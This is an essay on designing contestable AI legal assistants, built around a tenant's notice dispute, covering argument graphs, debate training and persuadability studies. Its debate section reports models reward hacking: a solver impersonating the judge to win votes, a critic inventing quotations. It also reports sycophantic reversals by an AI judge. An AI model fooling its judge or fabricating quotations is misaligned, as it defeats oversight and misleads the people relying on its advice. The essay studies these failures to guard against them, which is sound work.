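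The second is relevant evidence that was left out of the decision, such as a text message in which the landlord agreed to extend the deadline. The third is disagreement among equally good models, which the paper calls predictive multiplicity. Suppose ten equally good models assess the tenant's file, and seven classify her notice as late and three as on time. Whichever answer is right, at least three models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. By Huang and Grote's standards, that would justify a review but not a reversal. Agreement among the models would prove much less, because all ten could misread the same printout and the calculation assumes that the recorded facts are correct.

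This definition suits the dispute over the tenant's date, because there is a fact about when she sent her email, but it suits disputes about the law less well. A court partly settles whether an email counts as "written notice" by deciding the question, so the answer is not a hidden fact like whether a borrower will repay. The definition also deliberately covers only decisions that are wrong by the decision-maker's own standards, so the passenger who argues that the damages cap is unjust would need another basis for her challenge. The paper also assumes that the person and the institution both want an accurate decision, but in court the landlord has good reason to resist the tenant's evidence.

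### A score for challenges

A trial could use this idea of a justified challenge to measure whether readers challenge advice when they should. Suppose readers see 200 AI legal memos, 100 with the wrong conclusion and 100 with the right one. One group gets the memos in a confident style. A second gets them with a blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check this memo". A third gets memos that give a source for each step and end with the best counterargument. The numbers in this example are invented.

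| Style of memo | Wrong memos challenged | Right memos challenged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Sourced steps and counterargument | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 |

The score is the share of wrong memos that readers challenge minus the share of right memos that they challenge. Readers who challenged at random would score about 0, and readers who challenged every wrong memo and no right ones would score 1. The disclaimer has the lowest score because it makes readers almost equally suspicious of right and wrong memos. It also produces the most challenges, 115, nearly four times as many as the confident style, so a court that looked only at the number of challenges would be misled about how well it worked.

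### What the score leaves out

The score gives equal weight to catching an error and avoiding an unnecessary challenge, though one often matters more than the other. Compared with sourced steps, the disclaimer leads people to catch five more wrong memos but also to make 40 more unnecessary challenges. It would be the better choice if missing an error did more than eight times as much harm as an unnecessary challenge. That is unlikely in a dispute over a parking fine but quite plausible if the memo could lead to an eviction or a prison sentence.

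That calculation assumes that half of all memos are wrong. If only 100 in every 1,000 were wrong and readers challenged them at the same rates, they would make 60 justified challenges and 495 unnecessary ones with the disclaimer, compared with 55 and 135 with sourced steps. The disclaimer would help readers catch five more errors but add 360 unnecessary challenges, so it would be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than 72 times as harmful as an unnecessary challenge. Court staff would also find a real error in only about one in nine challenges made with the disclaimer, and might stop reading them carefully.

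The score counts any challenge to a wrong memo as a success, even if the reader challenges it for the wrong reason. The tenant's appeal about ventilation would have raised the score without changing anything for her. Researchers could avoid this by asking readers to mark the sentence they think is wrong and counting only those who find the error.

An average can also conceal who is able to challenge. Suppose that lawyers read half of the sourced memos and self-represented litigants read the other half:

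| Reader | Wrong memos challenged | Right memos challenged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Self-represented litigants | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.00 |
| Everyone | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.40 |

The overall score is the same as before, but the litigants did no better than chance. A court that adopted sourced memos because of the 0.40 score might mainly help people who already had a lawyer. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for different readers, and include people with little time, weak reading skills or limited knowledge of the court's language.

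Courts currently leave much of this testing to the people least able to do it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates. Under them, legal aid programmes are expected to track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise tests. A small legal aid office might see only a few wrong memos in a month, far too few to tell a score of 0.05 from one of 0.40. A court system could pool memos from many offices and run the trial once for all of them.

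## Building and training an assistant whose reasoning can be attacked step by step

A reader who wants to attack AI legal advice first has to work out which sentences the conclusion depends on. Researchers have proposed two ways to make this easier. One is an argument graph, which shows which claims support or attack which others, so that a person can dispute one claim and see what happens to the conclusion. The other is to train a model against an opponent that looks for its mistakes. A graph makes the stated reasoning easier to follow, but someone has to choose the numbers in it, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training against an opponent has made models slightly more accurate at mathematics, but the opponents also learn to win with bad arguments, and there is very little evidence about legal advice.

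### How an argument graph reaches a conclusion

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs in which links connect claims. Each claim has a base score between 0 and 1 for how credible it is before anyone considers the other claims. Each link is either a support or an attack, and has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it counts. A claim's contribution along a link is its strength multiplied by the link's weight.

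Suppose the landlord had openly disputed the date of the tenant's notice, and had filed a maintenance log whose first entry about mould is from April 2. The claim to settle, "the tenant gave notice in time", starts at 0.5. Her email of March 4 supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the log attacks it with a strength of 0.4. Both links have the full weight of 1.

DF-QuAD, one of several standard rules for combining these numbers, has four steps:

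1. Subtract each supporter's contribution from 1 and multiply the results together. With one supporter, this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
2. Do the same for the attackers, which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
3. Subtract the first result from the second: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive number means that the support is stronger than the attack.
4. Move the base score that fraction of the way towards 1, or towards 0 if the number is negative. Here the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6.

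Suppose the landlord argues that the email probably went to his spam folder, and this cuts the email's weight to one third. The email then contributes only 0.2, so step 3 gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the claim falls to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4. If the court treats anything above 0.5 as proved, the tenant goes from winning to losing without any new evidence.

She can respond in several ways:

| Change to the graph | Support contributes | Attack contributes | "Notice was in time" |
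|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Landlord cuts the weight of the email | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tenant then shows that the log has no entries at all for March (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tenant instead adds a delivery receipt (0.5) | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The third row works because an attack on an attacker helps the original claim. In the fourth row, one new document undoes everything the landlord achieved. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses similar graphs to review AI-written descriptions of data, also finds that adding or removing an argument can change a result more than modestly changing the argument's score. A right to add claims is therefore more useful to a litigant than a right to comment on the scores.

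### Finding the link that matters

Yin and colleagues ask how to change the weights so that a claim reaches a chosen strength. They first work out which strengths are possible. In the tenant's graph, giving the email no weight and the log full weight lowers the claim's strength to 0.3, and reversing those weights raises it to 0.8. No weights can move it outside that range, so a tenant who needed 0.9 would have to find more evidence.

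The algorithm next changes each weight very slightly and recalculates the claim's strength. In this example, that strength is 0.5 + (0.3 × the email's weight) − (0.2 × the log's weight), so the email's link matters one and a half times as much as the log's. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effect, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats the process until the claim's strength is within 0.01 of the target.

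Suppose the landlord wants to go from 0.6 to 0.4. The log already has its full weight, so the algorithm cuts the email's weight to about one third, as he did above. If the tenant then wants to get back to 0.6, the algorithm raises the email's weight to about 0.79 and cuts the log's to about 0.69. The ranking of links shows where a change would have the most effect, but the algorithm doesn't pick out a single link to change.

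Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs, 100 of each size. In the first set, which had up to 100 claims per graph, it always reached the target and took under 1.5 seconds on average. The tests did not involve people or real disputes.

The main example is a film recommendation, where a viewer disagrees with a film's score of 0.827 and would prefer 0.3. Adjusting the weights until he is happy makes sense there, because the recommendation is supposed to match his taste. But a court's ruling should not depend on what either party prefers. The landlord and the tenant could each run the algorithm and get the result they wanted, and the judge would still not know which of them was right.

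The ranking is more useful in court than the new weights. If both sides had seen from the graph before the hearing that the case depended on the date of the tenant's notice, they would not have spent the whole hearing on ventilation.

### Objections that are not about weights

In the original tenancy example, the judge's assistant wrongly said that she gave notice on April 2. Reducing the weight of that claim would have made it count less, but would not have corrected the date.

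*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of challenge that suits this error better, a dialogue in which the institution and the affected person take turns. The person can object that a fact is wrong, that the institution applied the wrong rule or misapplied the right one, or that someone in the same position got a different answer. A bare assertion is the weakest kind of argument, and the other side can simply deny it, which forces whoever made it to give a reason. Arguments that rest directly on a document are the strongest, although a person can still show that the system misread the document.

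The tenant could start by writing, "I did not give notice on April 2." The court would have to point to page one of Exhibit C, and she would answer with page two. She would not need to understand the graph or know what a weight is.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that argument graphs suit law better than other kinds of explanation, because legal rules have exceptions and one side's reasons can defeat the other's. They list testing in real courts among the remaining work.

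A correction could also help people in later cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, which builds a general graph of the arguments for and against each option and applies it to every case, so that correcting the graph also changes later decisions. The paper tests ArgEval on treatments for a type of brain tumour. If a court used a similar system, one tenant's complaint about a misread email printout could protect the next tenant. Corrections about the law need more care, because if one tenant persuaded the court to count emails as written notice in the general graph, the change would affect landlords who had no chance to argue against it.

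### Who sets the numbers?

The method of calculation is fixed, but *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* notes that an assessor has to choose each base score, which the framework requires to be between 0 and 1. In court, even the starting score of 0.5 is a legal decision. A designer might reason that the tenant has to prove her case and start the claim at 0.3. The same email and log would then give 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44, and she would lose. She might never notice the 0.3 in the settings, though she could challenge a published rule about who has to prove what.

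The parties can't set the numbers, because each would choose those that favoured them. A model could set them instead, as in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), a legal AI competition entry that predicts decisions in tort cases (claims for wrongful harm). One model scores the claims and another detects which ones conflict. The system then works out which claims survive, and the decision follows from those. The loser could see which claim failed, but would find it very hard to dispute a neural network's score that came without reasons.

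*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests having one model write the arguments and another score them. This would help when a model favours its own text, but two models can still miss the same errors. This approach also leaves software to weigh the evidence, a task Quebec's guidelines reserve for judges.

The judge could set the numbers, but judges do not normally reason that way, and a figure like 0.6 suggests more precision than anyone has. For most court cases it would be better to leave the numbers out and show only the claims, their sources, and which claims support or attack others. Software could not calculate a winner from such a graph, but deciding who wins is the judge's job.

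### Does the graph show how the model decided?

In a system like the competition entry, the program calculates the outcome from the graph, so removing a claim can change the result. But the graph does not explain why the models produced those claims and scores. The problem is worse when a language model writes both the answer and the graph, because the model may have reached the answer in a way the graph does not show.

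*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system of this second kind. The system shows an argument graph beside each answer. Other language models check the graph and send it back for repair if most of them reject it. With some types of graph, users can add or remove claims and change the scores of claims. The model then has to adopt the changes or justify keeping its original graph.

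In their demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept her fourth request that month to review a paper. The graph rates accepting at 40%. One of its claims is that she has time. When she raises that claim's score from 0.60 to 0.90, the rating rises to 52%. She then submits the change with a note, and the model adopts it, drops one of its counterarguments and raises the rating to 63%.

That is how it should work if the user knows her own diary. But a landlord could use the same control to raise the score of his log, and the system would need a good reason to refuse him. The system's duty to justify a refusal is the most valuable part of the design for a court, but only if the system sometimes refuses.

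Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. They plan to test whether the graphs are faithful to that computation and whether they help people find errors planted in them. A court could check a graph the same way as written reasons, by removing the email from the tenant's file and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Training a model by debate

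In AI research, debate means that models argue for different answers, or one attacks another's answer, in front of a less knowledgeable judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges who could not read the passage under debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage is smaller when the judge can read it. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters revealing evidence rather than from better scrutiny of the arguments.

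Debate also protects against a bad adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid and climate change. A single adviser improved accuracy more than a debate did when the adviser was right, but reduced it sharply when the adviser was confidently wrong. A judge in court who reads only one AI memo runs the same risk of being misled.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested how debate affects a judge. The researchers used debate to train a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a solver that wrote a solution and a critic that attacked it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest, so six votes out of eight would give the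 solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The difference the critic made was larger after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

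The critic did not become an honest reviewer, though. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic routinely invented quotations, which easily fooled the judge.

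The judge voted only on the final answer, so a solver could earn the full reward with the right answer and bad reasoning. This is a further weakness for legal advice, because a litigant who wants to challenge the advice needs the reasoning to be right as well.

### One good critic may be enough

Elasky and colleagues added a critic to programming and logic problems without training any of the models. They compared five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge rejected wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

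The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. When it didn't help, judges tended to report the critic's objection as testimony without testing it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped only when the judge was weak. A legal assistant could therefore start with one independent critique, which would need few resources, and put the remaining effort into getting the reader to check it.

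### What it costs to make answers checkable

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make a model's solutions easier to check by rewarding it for solving school mathematics problems correctly in a way that convinced a weaker checker. The model also practised writing convincing wrong solutions, and the checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that this model got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

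Kim and Lee avoided almost all of the loss by dividing the work between two models. One solved the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrote the solution so that it was easy to check. The solver alone got 57.0% right and the combination got 56.9%, while a model they trained by a method like the older one got only 22.3%. They accept that this figure may be low partly because the model could not reason before writing its solution. All their models are small and old by current standards.

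They call the translator faithful because it almost always kept the solver's final answer, but it did not have to keep the solver's reasons. The legal equivalent would be a court clerk who learns that the landlord has won and then writes the most readable justification. They also did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Other ways of structuring an answer have had mixed effects on accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues made their solver write in short numbered steps, without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than with free-form solutions. In Nowak and colleagues' tests of general knowledge and reasoning, numerical argument graphs ranged from 3.0 percentage points more accurate to 5.1 points less accurate than ordinary written reasoning.

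An assistant that is easier to check can be worth a small loss of accuracy if readers catch more of its errors. Suppose an ordinary assistant writes 100 legal memos and gets 20 wrong, while a more checkable one gets 25 wrong. If readers catch 5 of the 20 errors but 15 of the 25, then 15 errors remain with the ordinary assistant and 10 with the checkable one. If readers catch only 5 either way, the checkable assistant is worse, because 20 errors remain instead of 15. It is also worse for a tenant who reads the advice alone, believes it and gives up her claim, because its advice is wrong more often.

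### Do AI judges respond to good legal arguments?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) has the most informative results on legal arguments. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and 20 configurations of the same or other models acted as judges. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits had counted.

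The stronger advocates won 58 to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. This is partly desirable, since a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would not be giving the parties a real hearing. But it also means that a party with a better AI tool would have a large advantage in the same case.

When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides' arguments, the winner also changed in 11 to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 11 to 18% for the large commercial models and may be lower for current ones. Even at these lower rates, no litigant should lose because her argument came second.

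It is unclear whether the AI judges chose the arguments that lawyers would prefer. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both graduates and the AI judges rated the same advocate highest, but neither graduate gave the lowest rating to the advocate that the AI judges rated lowest.

The way an objection is presented can affect how often a model changes its decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a case with an argument against the side it had earlier favoured, it changed its decision in 11 to 18% of trials. When the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer, it did so in 55 to 66%. The legal content was the same, so much of the difference probably came from a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, changing its decision less often when its earlier answer was included. A court that wants to know whether an objection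 is good should therefore put it to the assistant in a fresh session as well as in the original chat.

Research on predicting judgments has also used simulated lawyers. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), AI lawyers revise their arguments three times and submit the version that scores highest for accurate citation, logical organisation and depth. *Debate-Feedback* (2025) also uses debate to predict judgments, but it tested the method on only two datasets and did not closely study how much each of its checks contributed. Both papers predict what a court decided, which is a different task from helping a litigant find out that the court was wrong.

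### How far the comparison with a trial holds

Supporters of debate can point out that courts have relied on opposing advocates for centuries, even though advocates are paid to win rather than to be neutral. The experiments partly support this argument, because a motivated critic made it harder for the solver to fool the judge. Courts also limit the length of written arguments, much as Kenton and colleagues limited their critic.

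But courts control advocates in ways that the training did not. The other side can check a lawyer's quotations, and a court can fine a lawyer who invents one or remove them from the case. In training, the critic was penalised for inventing a quotation only if the judge noticed. Developers could fix much of this by having software compare every quotation with the file and penalising the critic for any that do not match. It would be harder to penalise a misleading argument made from accurate quotations.

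A simulated opponent also knows only what is in the file. It could easily have objected that page two of Exhibit C contains an earlier email from the tenant if it read the whole exhibit, but not if it read only the judge's summary. Suppose the landlord had also phoned the tenant on March 6 to say that he had got her email and would send someone. No document mentions the call, so only she could raise it. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps most when a debater has evidence that the judge lacks, and in a real dispute the person with that evidence is usually a party.

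A critic is therefore useful before the parties see the assistant's work, but it can't replace them. The tenant has a right to be heard herself, and she never chose the software to represent her. That remains true even if she has no lawyer, when a court might be most tempted to say that the software had already argued her side.

The person who checks the advice has limits too. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that an AI checker's accuracy fell to near chance on very hard questions when it lacked knowledge of the subject. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that people may make mistakes even when told exactly what to check. The tenant is well placed to confirm the date of her own email, but not to judge whether a ruling about commercial leases applies to her apartment. An assistant should ask her about the date and send the question about the ruling to a critic, a lawyer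 or the judge.

### A design specification

The table uses the tenant's case to show the features a legal assistant needs. Each feature exposes a particular kind of error but misses others.

| Feature | What the tenant would see | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the record | "Notice given April 2 (Exhibit C, page 1)" | A misread or invented fact | A document that the assistant left out |
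| List of unused pages | "Not used: Exhibit C, page 2" | An omission from the file | Evidence that nobody filed |
| Strongest counterargument | "Page 2 may contain an earlier notice" | One-sided reasoning or a missing authority | Facts that only a party knows |
| Marked uncertainty | "Courts disagree on whether an email is written notice" | A firm conclusion that rests on a weak step | A mistake that the assistant makes every time |
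| Objections to single steps | "I disagree with this date", with a written answer | A wrong premise or the wrong rule | An error that the reader does not recognise |
| Exportable log | A file with the sources, objections, answers and model version | An unexplained change, or an error repeated across cases | Work done in another program |

The links should lead to the exact passage, so that the tenant would see at once that the email on page one is the landlord's. Software that checks the links would not catch the tenant's error, because April 2 does appear on that page.

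A separate model should write the counterargument, with access to the whole file and not just the assistant's summary. The assistant should then have to answer the counterargument or change its conclusion. Developers should reward the second model for objections that hold up when checked against the file, and for saying so when it finds none, so that it doesn't always raise an objection. No published experiment seems to have tested this scheme on legal advice.

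The assistant should use tests to estimate its uncertainty, because models' ratings of their own confidence can be badly wrong. It could analyse the case several times, putting the landlord's arguments first in half the runs and the tenant's first in the other half. If the answer changed, it would mark the step where the analyses first differed. It should also explain in words what is uncertain, since a figure like "72% confident" doesn't tell the tenant what to look up.

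When someone objects to a step, the assistant should run the analysis again with the correction and show whether the conclusion changed. It should also be able to reject the objection if it gives a reason. For example, if the tenant's landlord writes that the email never existed, the assistant should answer that it is on page two of Exhibit C.

The log should record the documents, the instructions and the exact version of the model, or nobody will be able to repeat the analysis after an update. A party could export the sources, objections and answers, but the judge's instructions to the model would stay under seal.

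*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on eight properties, including traceability and independent audits. The score also covers practical help, such as support in several languages, fee waivers and clear deadlines. Institutions fill in the scoring questionnaire about themselves, so a court should also measure whether readers challenge wrong advice more often than right advice.

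Courts and developers can build this in stages and should start with links to the record. These can be added after the model has reasoned freely, which avoids most of the loss of accuracy that Kim and Lee describe. They would also have been enough to expose the error in the tenant's case. The critic and the repeated runs cost more, so a court might keep them for cases where the assistant evaluates the arguments, or where someone could lose a home or go to prison.
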